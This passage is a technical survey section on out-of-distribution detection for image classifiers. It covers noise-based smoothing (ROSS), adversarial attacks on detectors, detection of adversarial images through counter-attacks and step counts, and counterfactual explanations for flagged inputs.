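*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) replaces the directed steps with random noise. Its method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and computes an existing OOD score for every copy. The score can be fDBD, GEN, the energy score or the softmax probability.

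ROSS then replaces the score of the original image with the median score $S_{\text{med}}$, which is hard to manipulate because a few extreme values can't move it far. To measure instability, ROSS calculates the median absolute deviation $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from their median.

Rewarding every stable image would be a mistake, because a network can give an OOD image a consistently low score. ROSS therefore has a gate, $S_{95}$, which is the median score that 95% of held-out ID images exceed. The final score is

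$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right),$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$ in the main experiments. An image below the gate keeps its median score. For an image above the gate, ROSS multiplies the excess over $S_{95}$ by a factor that grows with stability.

Suppose the gate is 0.6. An image with a median of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.01 scores $0.6 + 0.3 \times 6 = 2.4$. With a deviation of 0.1, it would score $0.6 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 1.05$. An image with a median of 0.3 scores 0.3 regardless of its deviation.

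The gate works only if the underlying score is low for remote inputs. In the earlier three-class network, fDBD gave the remote embedding $C$ the same score as the typical embedding $A$. An image with an embedding like $C$ would pass the gate and, if its score were stable, receive the bonus.

The gate also limits how much stability can help. With a threshold of $S_{95}$, ROSS flags the same images as the median score alone, because the bonus never moves an image across the gate. Apart from chance differences in the noise, ROSS can achieve a lower FPR95 than the median only if more than 95% of the test ID images pass the gate. This may have happened with GEN on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 was 53.8% for the median and 45.8% for ROSS. With fDBD, the figures were 40.1% and 40.3%.

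### Whether stability adds anything to confidence

The ROSS experiments also tested stability alone, by treating images whose scores changed little as familiar. With GEN as the underlying score, this gave an AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10, but only 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, OOD images usually had steadier scores than ID images, contrary to the method's assumption. One possible reason is that noise can sharply reduce a high score, whereas a low score has little room to fall.

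Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the idea independently of these detectors. They applied six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, small increases in brightness and contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the label stays the same with how little the confidence changes.

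They explain why such a score may add little with a variant of the margin inequality that also appears in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). If a change to the image moves the vector of logits by a distance $\|\Delta\|$, the label can switch only if

$$\text{margin} \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|,$$

where the margin is the gap between the two highest logits. With a margin of 4, the logits must move by at least 2.83. The original output already contains the margin, so stability adds information only if $\|\Delta\|$ differs between the groups one wants to separate, among images with the same original logits.

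Among ordinary images with similar margins, the movement of the logits barely separated correct from incorrect predictions, with an AUROC of 51.5%, close to guessing. Stronger changes didn't help either. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, the consistency score's AUROC for identifying errors fell from 90.3% at the mildest setting to 75.5% at the strongest.

Kalita and Singh then tested OOD detection on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. For house numbers, the consistency score had an AUROC of 84.1%, compared with 89.0% for the softmax probability. For CIFAR-100 images, the figures were 84.4% and 85.3%. A score using only the noisy version of each image had an AUROC of 91.0% for house numbers and was better than the softmax probability in 39 of 42 runs. But Kalita and Singh had not predicted this result, and for CIFAR-100 images the noise-only score was slightly worse than the softmax probability.

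These results suggest that much of what looks like stability is confidence measured again with more computation. They don't rule out PRO, which searches for the most damaging change instead of applying a few standard ones.

### When someone attacks the detector

An attacker may want to fool the OOD detector as well as the classifier. Small changes to an OOD image can raise its score so that the detector accepts it, and small changes to an ID image can lower its score and cause a false alarm. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) notes that standard benchmarks such as OpenOOD cover only natural shifts and corruptions.

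Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with six OOD sets. A limit of 8/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | ID images altered: 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | OOD images altered: 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 68.44 | 48.73 | 27.89 | 57.81 | 25.06 | 3.76 |
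| fDBD | 76.23 | 58.89 | 35.54 | 69.51 | 43.52 | 17.86 |
| fDBD with PRO | 82.65 | 72.38 | 54.11 | 74.88 | 47.59 | 19.62 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 80.98 | 74.34 | 59.10 | 81.02 | 74.58 | 58.81 |

fDBD holds up better than the softmax probability but still fails badly. When OOD images are altered by up to 8/255, its AUROC falls to 17.86%, so an altered OOD image usually looks more familiar than a genuine ID image. ROSS raises this to 58.81%. That is a large improvement, but only a little better than guessing. At the usual threshold, fDBD with ROSS still accepts 82% of the altered OOD images.

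PRO helps much more when the attack lowers the scores of ID images than when it raises those of OOD images. On CIFAR-100 with a limit of 4/255, PRO even reduced fDBD's AUROC against altered OOD images from 30.4% to 28.4%. ODIN, by contrast, did better on that benchmark when OOD images were altered (31.4%) than when ID images were (27.8%). ROSS had similar results in both cases, as one would expect, since its noise favours neither direction.

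On CIFAR-100, ROSS doesn't restore useful detection against the strongest attack. With OOD images altered by up to 8/255, it raises fDBD's AUROC from 11.0% to 44.7%, which is still worse than guessing.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because the main attacks targeted the original score, such as fDBD, rather than the ROSS score computed from it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio also attacked ROSS directly with a method that accounts for its random noise. This attack was weaker than the main ones, leaving AUROC about three points higher, but they tried it only with five noisy copies and a limit of 4/255. Kalita and Singh found that detection with their own consistency score collapsed when the attack was also optimized for stability, although few of those attacks still changed the label.

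The tables also don't show how well the median score alone resists attacks. If only OOD images are altered and about 95% of ID images pass the gate, the gate argument implies that ROSS and the median have nearly the same FPR95. Most of the protection at that threshold would then come from taking the median over noisy copies, not from the stability bonus.

### The price on unaltered images

ROSS makes detection worse when inputs are not under attack. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, fDBD with ROSS had an average FPR95 of 40.3% and an AUROC of 86.6% across six OOD sets. The earlier counterfactual-distance experiments used three of those sets (house numbers, textures and Places365) and OpenOOD networks of the same type. On these three sets, plain fDBD averaged an FPR95 of 25.3% and an AUROC of 92.7% in the earlier experiments, while fDBD with ROSS averaged 38.9% and 86.8%.

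The amount of noise controls this trade-off. The next table shows the AUROC of ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, for unaltered images and for OOD images altered by up to 8/255.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Unaltered | OOD images altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 50.46 |

The main experiments used a noise level of 0.1. On unaltered images, AUROC is more than six points lower at this level than at the lowest one, and FPR95 rises from 32.2% to 45.8%, though Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio describe the loss on these images as minimal. The lowest level is slightly better than plain GEN on unaltered images, but offers almost no protection against the strongest attack. The extra running time is a smaller problem because the 25 copies can go through the network together. With the softmax probability as the score, the time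 per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

None of the ROSS experiments test the counterfactual-distance detector, and its performance under attack can't be inferred from the figures for fDBD. Like fDBD, counterfactual distance depends on the embedding, so an attack could raise an OOD image's score by moving its embedding away from other classes' training examples. How large a change this would take is unknown.

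## Recognising adversarial inputs by the effort needed to change their label

An attacker who only wants a wrong label can ignore the OOD detector and alter an ordinary ID image until the classifier mislabels it. The altered image's distance from the nearest boundary may still reveal the attack. Suppose a photograph of a cat is 3 units from the nearest boundary. An attack designed to make the smallest successful change moves it 3.01 units, just far enough to switch the label to "dog". The altered image is now 0.01 units from a boundary, so its label can be switched again with a change 300 times smaller than the original photograph would have needed.

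Other attacks continue past the boundary, using all of a fixed budget to make the network as wrong as possible. Suppose the boundary is flat and the original cat photograph is 3 units from it. An attack that moves straight across with a budget of 7 units leaves the altered photograph 4 units beyond the boundary, so it is harder to relabel than the original. Studies of this idea have reached opposite conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from the attacks they used.

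### Attacking the image a second time

In 2018, Worzyk and Kramer proposed attacking every incoming image and using the size of the resulting change to decide whether someone had already attacked it. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, proved that this works for one attack under certain conditions. The attack is the one by Carlini and Wagner, which Liu and Qin later used to check fDBD's formula. To change the label of an image $x_0$ of class $t$, it minimises

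$$\|x - x_0\|^2 + a \cdot \max\left(\ell_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} \ell_i(x),\; 0\right).$$

The first term penalises the size of the change. The second, with weight $a$, penalises $x$ while the network still assigns it to class $t$. Once the label has changed, the second term is zero and the first pulls $x$ back towards the original image. A successful attack therefore converges to a point on the boundary of the new class's region, not inside it.

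A counter-attack applies the same procedure to the image that the first attack produced. If that image is within $\varepsilon$ of the limit point on the boundary, the counter-attack stays within $3\varepsilon$ of the limit point, as long as its steps are small enough and the network meets some technical conditions. The counter-attack therefore changes the image by at most $4\varepsilon$. Running the first attack for longer makes $\varepsilon$ smaller, so this second change shrinks towards zero. An unaltered image practically never lies exactly on a boundary, so altered images become easier to detect as the attacker minimises the first change more carefully, and the AUROC approaches 100%.

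Rottmann and colleagues could not check these conditions on large networks, so they tested the detector empirically. On CIFAR-10, they compared 5,000 unaltered test images with attacked versions of the other 5,000. When both attacks minimised Euclidean distance, the AUROC was 99.1%. On ImageNet, with 500 images in each group, it was 96.0%.

The two attacks can use different distance measures. With three options for each attack, the AUROC ranged from 89.2% to 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.6% to 99.7% on ImageNet. The lowest CIFAR-10 results came from first attacks that changed as few pixels as possible. Rottmann and colleagues suggest that the coarse steps of these attacks lowered the results, which makes sense because a coarse step is more likely to overshoot the boundary.

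At one threshold, the CIFAR-10 detector found 4,817 of the 5,000 attacked images and wrongly flagged 208 of the 5,000 unaltered ones. The paper's text gives only 56 misses and 16 false alarms, but those figures don't fit the 96.1% accuracy it also reports. False alarms were more common when both attacks minimised the largest change to any pixel value. In that setting, the detector found 984 of 1,000 attacked images but also flagged 163 of 1,000 unaltered ones.

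The counter-attack also usually restored the correct label. With Euclidean distance, 99.9% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the attacked ImageNet images returned to their original class, because the nearest boundary was the one the first attack had just crossed. When the first attack aimed for a particular wrong class, only 73.3% of the CIFAR-10 images returned, probably because the nearest boundary then often belongs to a third class.

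### Counting steps instead of measuring distance

Finding the smallest change that alters an input's label is slow, and so is estimating the size of that change. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Attack as Defense* that the gradient-based estimate by Weng and colleagues took 1,150 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 image. Zhao's team therefore ran a standard attack on each input and counted the steps it needed to change the label. The attack must move in many small steps, because a single-step attack would give the same count for every image.

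The simplest detector needs no adversarial examples. It records the number of steps needed to change the label of each of 1,000 unaltered images, then flags any new input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below their average. This threshold wrongly flags about 10% of unaltered images.

The next table shows how much the results on CIFAR-10 depended on the attack used to make the adversarial images. Weng and colleagues estimated the distances for 100 images of each kind. The AUROC, in per cent, is for detection using step counts from an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient.

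| Images | Estimated boundary distance | AUROC of the step count |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.385 | – |
| Altered in one large step | 0.274 | 71.2 |
| Altered in repeated gradient steps | 0.033 | 86.4 |
| Altered in as few pixels as possible | 0.013 | 95.5 |
| Altered as little as possible (Carlini and Wagner) | 0.0005 | 99.8 |

The closer an attack left its images to the boundary, the better the step count detected them. With the one-step attack, the difference in distance was small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the poor result to the network's low accuracy (80.3% on the test images), which made ordinary images easy to attack too.

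On a second CIFAR-10 network, the one-step attack was easier to detect, with an AUROC of 89.9%. But the AUROC for the Carlini-Wagner attack was only 91.8%, compared with 99.0% for DeepFool, which also looks for a short path to the boundary. The two networks came from different research groups, which chose their own attack settings. The name of an attack is therefore not enough to predict how far past the boundary its images will lie.

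The method can also cause many false alarms. On the second CIFAR-10 network, the detector needed an average of 14 queries to change the label of an adversarial image and 65 for an unaltered one. A threshold that caught 93.0% of the adversarial images also flagged about a quarter of the unaltered ones. On ImageNet, the detector needed an average of only one query for adversarial images and four for unaltered ones, and it caught 95.2% of the adversarial images while flagging 10.4% of the unaltered ones.

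### Attacks that go past the boundary

Two years earlier, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann had found the opposite order in *The Odds are Odd* (2019). They attacked a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with a method that could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the smallest limit at which the attack succeeded on almost every image. Even after the label had changed, the attack kept making the network's answer worse within that limit.

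Roth and colleagues then used DeepFool to measure each image's distance to the nearest boundary. The originals were slightly closer on average, at 0.27 compared with 0.37 for the adversarial images. The researchers concluded that closeness to a boundary does not by itself explain why adversarial examples can be detected.

On average, the label changed 43% of the way along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, so the remaining 57% lay beyond the boundary. If the boundary were flat, the adversarial image would be $57/43 \approx 1.33$ times as far from it as the original. The measured distances give a similar ratio of $0.37/0.27 \approx 1.37$. A crossing before the halfway point is therefore enough to explain why the adversarial images were farther from the boundary than the originals. This doesn't contradict the result for minimal attacks, in which the crossing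 comes at the very end of the line.

Zhao and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied how far the Carlini-Wagner attack required the logit of the wrong class to lead the others. On CIFAR-10, raising the required lead from 0 to 6 increased the average number of steps needed to relabel an attacked image from 1.4 to 24.5. However, it also doubled the average size of the attack's original change to the image, from 0.41 to 0.82.

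One remaining discrepancy is that the repeated gradient attack in the table produced images much closer to the boundary than unaltered ones, even though it is closely related to the attack that Roth and colleagues used. The estimate by Weng and colleagues can be low merely because the network's output is steep near an image, but the step counts also indicated that these images were closer. The two groups may have used different limits or stopping rules, since an attack of this type that stops as soon as the label changes behaves much like a minimal attack.

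The detector by Roth and colleagues adds random noise to an image many times and measures the average change in the gap between the predicted class's logit and each other class's logit. It does this without finding the nearest boundary. In an adversarial image, the noise tends to shift the logits back towards the original class. On the seven-layer network, the detector flagged 95.0% of adversarial images and 0.8% of unaltered ones.

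They attribute this to the shape of the region around an adversarial image, which they describe as a cone surrounded by the original class. The distance to the boundary depends only on the shortest way out of the region, whereas the response to noise depends on many directions. An adversarial image can therefore be as far from the nearest boundary as an ordinary image and still respond differently to noise. Against an attack designed to account for the noise, the detector still flagged 75.5% of adversarial images, and it wrongly flagged 2.8% of unaltered ones.

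### Flagging images that are too hard to relabel

An attacker can make an image more stable under noise by pushing it deeper into the wrong class. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to detect such images by flagging those that are too far from a decision boundary.

This method builds on theoretical work which suggests that in spaces with very many dimensions, natural images lie close to the boundary of every other class. Random noise still rarely changes their label, because few directions lead to a nearby boundary. A natural image should therefore be stable under random noise but easy to relabel with a gradient-based attack. An ordinary attack leaves the image so close to a boundary that noise easily disturbs the network's output. If the attacker makes the image stable under noise, changing its label again should take more steps than it would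 for a natural image.

Yu and colleagues' detector measures how much an image's softmax probabilities change under noise, how many steps it takes to reach a randomly chosen class, and how many it takes to reach any other class. It flags the image if any of these numbers is too high. Zhao and colleagues instead flag an image when the number of steps is too low. Their rule treats an image that changes label after one step as suspicious, but the same image passes both of Yu and colleagues' step tests, so only the noise test can catch it.

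On ImageNet, the combined detector did well against attackers who did not know about it. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 3% of its range, the detector caught about 98% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. With a limit of 10%, which often left visible distortion, it caught 89.6% of the images from one attack but only 57.0% of those from another.

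Yu and colleagues also designed attacks against their own detector. In the worst case, the detector caught 49% of adversarial images while flagging 20% of unaltered ones. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught 20%, and an older detector caught almost none. The attacks had trouble passing both kinds of test at once. Against one version, the noise test alone caught 58.5% of adversarial images and the test with a randomly chosen class caught 20.5%. Against another version, the figures were 6.6% and 72.4%.

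The results on CIFAR-10 were worse, with a worst case of 37.4% at the same false alarm rate. Yu and colleagues explain that CIFAR-10 fits neither of their assumptions. Its images have far fewer pixels and so tend to lie farther from the boundaries, and networks trained on it are less stable under noise. This agrees with later results from Zhao and colleagues, whose attack needed far fewer queries to relabel unaltered ImageNet images than unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector where the assumptions fail. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds per unaltered image.

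Later tests by attackers who knew how the detector worked undid much of the protection that Yu and colleagues had reported.

Zhao and colleagues tried to protect their detector by using the fact that moving an image deeper into the wrong class takes a larger, more visible change. On handwritten digits, they combined the step count with an autoencoder that flags images it can't reproduce well. The autoencoder missed 21% of the adversarial images with the smallest changes but caught all of those with the largest. The step count missed about 3% of the images with the largest changes and none of those with the smallest. Together, the two detectors caught every adversarial image.

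On CIFAR-10, they combined the step count with adversarial training, which forces an attacker to make larger changes, and set a limit on the size of the change. At most 3% of the attacks then succeeded. These results are encouraging, but the attacks varied only one setting of one method, and the experience with Yu and colleagues' detector is a reason to wait for independent tests.

### Whether adversarial images are out of distribution

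Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that adversarial images are not OOD inputs. They reason that a change too small to affect what an image shows, such as an almost invisible alteration to a picture of a cat, can't move the image out of the training distribution. If adversarial images were OOD, an ordinary OOD detector should flag them.

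The test used images that a ten-step attack had altered to fool the classifier, changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Nine detectors, each pairing an OOD score with a training method, used thresholds that accepted 95% of unaltered ID images. They flagged between 4.0% and 13.0% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and between 0.1% and 8.1% on CIFAR-100.

These rates are low, given that the threshold flags 5% of unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, the softmax probability flagged only 0.06% of the adversarial images, so by this measure they appeared more in-distribution than unaltered ones. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 7.1% on CIFAR-10 and 4.3% on CIFAR-100, although Lee and colleagues had proposed it for detecting adversarial attacks as well as OOD inputs.

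The low detection rates aren't enough to establish what adversarial images are, because they also depend on the attack. An attack that continues after the label has changed can give the wrong class a very high probability, which the softmax detector counts as evidence that the image is in distribution. A minimal attack leaves two classes nearly tied, so neither can have a probability much above 50%, and the detector would probably flag many more of the images.

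In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) measured distances between images and decision boundaries in the 64-dimensional embedding space of a CIFAR-10 network. Across the test set, every adversarial image was closer to a boundary than any training or test image, so a simple threshold on that distance caught them all. One test image was 2.494 from the nearest boundary, while its adversarial version was only 0.0001 away. The attack also moved this image closer to the training data, reducing its distance to the convex hull of the training embeddings (the set of all their weighted averages) from 0.845 to 0.640.

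Yousefzadeh recommends measuring this distance between embeddings, because in pixel space even genuine images are often very close to a decision boundary. The counter-attack results suggest that pixel distance can also work, as long as adversarial images are much closer to a boundary than genuine ones. Yousefzadeh also warns that an attacker may be able to design adversarial images whose embeddings are not close to the boundaries.

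An OOD score that averages distances over all classes could miss an image that lies almost on a boundary. Yousefzadeh gives the distances from the embedding of a cat photograph to the regions of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. They range from 2.55 to 3.85 and average 3.21. If an attack reduced the smallest distance to zero and left the others unchanged, the average would fall only to 2.93. A real attack would change the other distances too, but the calculation shows how little one boundary affects a score like fDBD's. The nearest distance alone, which Liu and Qin found to be a worse OOD score than the average, is much more sensitive to a minimal attack.

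Whether adversarial images count as OOD therefore depends on the definition. If OOD means "drawn from a different distribution", attacked images qualify, because no detector could separate them from unaltered images with an AUROC of 99% if both had the same distribution. If only new classes count, as in most OOD benchmarks, a slightly altered image of a cat is ID. The second definition is more useful for deciding what to do with a flagged image, because a counter-attack may recover the correct label of an adversarial cat image, while every label the network can give an image of an unknown class is wrong.

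### Signals from inside the network

The evidence best supports using effort to detect attacks that make the smallest possible change. Its main weakness as a defence is that the attacker decides how far past the boundary to push the input. The number of steps needed to change the label also depends on the attack the detector itself uses, and running that attack on every input takes time.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, instead measured how much each layer of the network amplified the difference between an original image and an altered version. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, at least one layer amplified the difference beyond its normal range for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. In the attacked images, a single layer accounted for 70% of the total amplification on average. They compared their detector with older ones,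 including the method of Yu and colleagues.

A detector in use has no original image to compare the input with, so Yun and colleagues train small additional networks on unaltered images to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the final embedding. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. Their method combines this signal with a second score, which rises when a mild transformation of the image changes the network's prediction a lot but its intermediate outputs only a little. Neither score requires a search for the decision boundary.

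## What the counterfactual shows a person about a flagged input

Searching for counterfactuals is slower than computing a formula such as fDBD's, but it also returns examples that a person can look at. Stoica and colleagues present these examples as what sets their detector apart from its competitors.

They also say that the explanation adds no running time, which is nearly true. The neighbour search already measures the distance from the input's embedding to the training embeddings of every other class to compute the score, and keeping the four closest of each class instead of one adds almost no time. The score ignores the predicted class, though, so showing examples of that class requires computing the distances to its training embeddings too. The system also has to store the training images. The other search, NICE, is less suitable because it returns an embedding that mixes coordinates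 of two examples. No training image has that embedding, so showing it would require another network that turns embeddings back into images.

### Two digits and their neighbours

For a flagged image, the procedure displays the $k$ closest training images from the predicted class and the $k$ closest from each other class. If there are too many other classes, it uses only the closest ones. It orders the classes, and the images within each class, by distance. Stoica and colleagues demonstrate it with $k = 4$ on the network trained only on the digits 0 to 5, so the operator sees 24 images.

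One of their two examples is the 8 that the network reads as a 3. The closest 3s resemble it in places but are plainly a different digit. The 2s are even closer than the 3s, and the 1s are the farthest away. None of the 24 images looks like an 8, so the operator can conclude the input belongs to no class the network knows.

The other example is an oddly written 5 that the network reads as a 0. The closest 0s look quite different from it. The 5s are closer and resemble the image, so the operator can see the network's mistake and supply the right label.

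In both cases, another class is closer than the predicted one. That is a good reason to distrust the label, but it doesn't show whether the image is new or misread. An operator who always switched to the closest class would correct the 5 but relabel the 8 as a 2. Anyone can tell the two cases apart by looking at the digits, but only a specialist could do so with tissue samples.

Stoica and colleagues treat the 5 as a case of distribution shift and say the detector was right to flag it, because it lies in a sparse region of the data. But the detector doesn't measure sparsity. It gives low scores to embeddings close to other classes' examples, which here include the other 5s. If the 5 is a rare ID input, flagging it is a false alarm, though a useful one because the network has misread the image.

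On the unseen digits 6 to 9, the detector's AUROC was 89.20% and its FPR95 was 44.26%, so it would miss about 44 of every 100 unseen digits and give an operator no explanation for them.

According to Stoica and colleagues, the counterfactuals can highlight which features of an OOD input are unlike the known classes. A neighbour in embedding space only gives the operator an image to compare with the input. It doesn't show which pixels to change, so the operator has to work out which of the many differences matter. Distances in that space also depend on the features the network learned for telling its own classes apart, so the closest image may not be the one a person would choose.

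It is unknown whether the display helps anyone, because Stoica and colleagues leave a user study to future work. They expect the display to reduce over-reliance on the network and increase trust in the alarm. A study should include false alarms, because people may find reasons to agree with any alarm shown with a row of slightly different images.

### Asking what would make the input normal

The neighbours show which other labels the network might have given. An operator may instead want to know what would have to be different for the detector to raise no alarm. This is also a counterfactual, but for the detector's verdict instead of the classifier's label. With the score $S$ and threshold $\tau$ from before, the task is to find

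$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \; \text{dist}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x') \geq \tau.$$

For this kind of counterfactual, a larger change means a more atypical input, because the change has to reach the normal data and not just another label. *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2023) uses a toy dataset with two known classes in a plane, centred at $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, and a group of OOD points centred at $(0, 2)$. Like the outlying embedding in the earlier three-class plane, the point $(0, 2)$ is at the boundary but far from typical, 3.6 units from the centre of either class.

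### Changing one kind of feature at a time

Keshtmand and colleagues split the counterfactual change into two steps to show what makes an input unfamiliar. In their example, the training data consist of red triangles and blue circles, and the classifier has to tell the shapes apart. A purple hexagon is far-OOD because both its colour and its shape are new. Changing its colour gives a blue hexagon, which is near-OOD. Changing its shape as well gives a blue circle, which is ID.

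For real data, the method has to find out which features play the role of shape and which play the role of colour:

1. It describes each input by its principal components, which are the directions in which the training data vary most.
2. It divides the components into a set that predicts the class well and a set that says little about it. In the toy dataset, the horizontal component leaves 0.002 bits of uncertainty about the class, and the vertical one leaves the full 1 bit.
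3. It models the training data's values in each set with Gaussian distributions.
4. It alters the input to make the class-irrelevant components as probable as possible under this model, then does the same for the class-relevant ones.

A large change in one of the two steps suggests that the features changed in that step are the reason the input is OOD. Keshtmand and colleagues also ran each step on its own on five tables of mostly medical data, and the step for class-relevant features always needed the larger change. For wine samples, the changes added up to 11.2 for class-relevant features and 2.7 for the others. Part of this difference may come from the method, because it pulls every input towards the middle of a class instead of stopping as soon as the input would pass as normal.

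The full method needed a smaller total change than three standard counterfactual searches on four of the five datasets. On thyroid data, the total was 3.6, compared with at least 9.7 for the others. The method suits only data with few features, because finding the right division means comparing many combinations of components. A later version, *Counterfactual generation for Out-of-Distribution data* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2026), extends the tests to images and again reports better explanations than existing methods.

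### The smallest change that removes an outlier

Amico, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *DCFO*, solve the minimisation problem for one widely used detector, the local outlier factor (LOF). LOF compares how densely the data surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours:

$$\text{LOF}(p) = \frac{\text{average density at the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } p}{\text{density at } p}.$$

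The density at a point is 1 divided by its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. To stop very close pairs from distorting this average, the distance to a neighbour never counts as less than that neighbour's distance to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. A typical point has an LOF of about 1, and a common rule flags points above 1.5 as OOD.

Suppose a point's neighbours lie close together, about 3 units away, and each has a density of 1. The point's own density is about 1/3, so its LOF is 3, and it has to move about 1.5 units towards them to reach the threshold. A point 6 units away has an LOF of 6 and has to move about 4.5 units. But points with the same LOF can need to move different distances. A point 0.6 units from a cluster with a density of 10 also has an LOF of 6, but it only has to move 0.45 units.

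Finding the smallest change is difficult because the LOF can jump when a moving point acquires a new neighbour, and an ordinary gradient search can't handle such jumps. DCFO therefore divides the space into regions in which the point's neighbours, and their neighbours, stay the same. Within each region, the LOF is smooth almost everywhere. The search holds these neighbours fixed and looks for the closest point that meets the threshold. If that point is in the same region, the search ends. Otherwise, it restarts from that point or, if it has already tried the new region, from another point it passed on the way.

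In an example with a strict threshold of 1.10, the outlier starts with an LOF of 1.89. The first search crosses into another region and ends at 1.11. The second search starts from there and reaches 1.10.

Amico and colleagues tested DCFO on 50 tabular datasets, and it found a valid counterfactual for every outlier. A general-purpose search called Baycon succeeded for 84%, and EACE, a genetic algorithm designed for outliers, for 38%. Moving each outlier onto the nearest normal record worked in 88% of cases. The move can fail because it also changes the densities around that record. In one small example, the two points together had a local outlier factor of 1.56, above the threshold of 1.5. DCFO's changes were also smaller. On a diabetes dataset, the average distance was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for Baycon and 2.2 for the move to the nearest normal record.

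A counterfactual is easier to act on than a list of neighbours. If a factory's temperature sensor triggers an alarm, the counterfactual shows which reading to change, and how, to make the input normal. It doesn't show whether the machine is overheating or the sensor is broken. Users can also keep features fixed if nobody can change them, such as a person's age. When Amico and colleagues fixed up to half the features at random, DCFO still found a counterfactual for 87% of outliers, compared with 73% for Baycon.

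### Several normal versions of one image

The smallest change that makes a detector classify an image as normal could be as meaningless to a person as an adversarial perturbation. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) therefore train a generator network to redraw a flagged image as a normal one. The network receives the image, a target anomaly score and a number that selects one of several kinds of change.

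Training rewards the generator for producing images that reach the target score and that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. A third network is trained to identify which kind of change the generator made to each image, which keeps the kinds distinct. Two further terms keep the changes small. One requires the generator to reproduce an image when the target equals the image's current score, and the other requires it to be able to reverse its own changes.

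In one test, the normal images were any red digit and the digit 1 in any colour. The generator turned a green 7 into a green 1 by erasing the horizontal bar, and into a red 7 by changing the colour. A heatmap, which marks the pixels that contribute most to an anomaly score, highlighted the bar but not the colour. When speed signs were the normal images, the generator turned a sign for the end of an 80 km/h limit into an 80 km/h limit sign.

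Such pictures can also expose a bad detector. Liznerski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the same normal digits from blue anomalies only. Its AUROC for anomalies of all colours was 75%, compared with 98% for a detector whose training anomalies were a broad collection of coloured letters. For a cyan 5 or a yellow 8, the generator produced pictures that the classifier rated as normal but that didn't look normal to a person. This suggests that the classifier had learned mainly to reject blue.

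### Counterfactuals that are themselves out of distribution

A counterfactual can fail as an explanation because it is itself OOD. Keshtmand and colleagues used several standard searches, including one in the style of Wachter and colleagues that changed the label of each OOD input. On the wine data, an OOD score still separated these altered inputs from real ID data with an AUROC of 100%, so a person could not learn from the new label what a normal wine sample looks like.

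With the two-step method, the AUROC on the same data was 86%, so most of its counterfactuals were also recognisable. On the diabetes data it was 5%. A perfect imitation of ID data would give 50%, so these counterfactuals looked more typical than nearly all the real records, which is expected because the method pulls inputs towards the middle of a class. The comparison also appears to favour the two-step method, because the score seems to be based on the same probabilities that the method maximises.

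Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, had already proposed checking counterfactuals with OOD detectors. One measure they use, the trust score, divides the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class. The misread 8 and 5 would both score below 1 on this measure. They also use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and records the average confidence and how much it varies.

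The first test of the trust score used a digit classifier. Photographs of clothing had significantly lower trust scores than new digits, even though the network often classified shirts as 8s with about 99% confidence. Images that the local outlier factor (LOF) flagged had an average trust score of 0.97, compared with 1.32 for the rest. However, a trust score near 1 is ambiguous because the image can be between two classes or far from both.

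Delaney and colleagues then generated counterfactuals for digits that the network had misclassified. A search in the style of Wachter and colleagues produced images that often looked the same as the originals and had almost the same trust scores. A method guided by typical examples of the target class gave blurry images, with an average dropout confidence of 67%, compared with 93% for the nearest unlike neighbours. These neighbours usually differ from the input more than a generated counterfactual would, but they are real training images, so they can't be unrealistic as generated images can. The display by Stoica and colleagues has the same advantage because it also uses only real training images.

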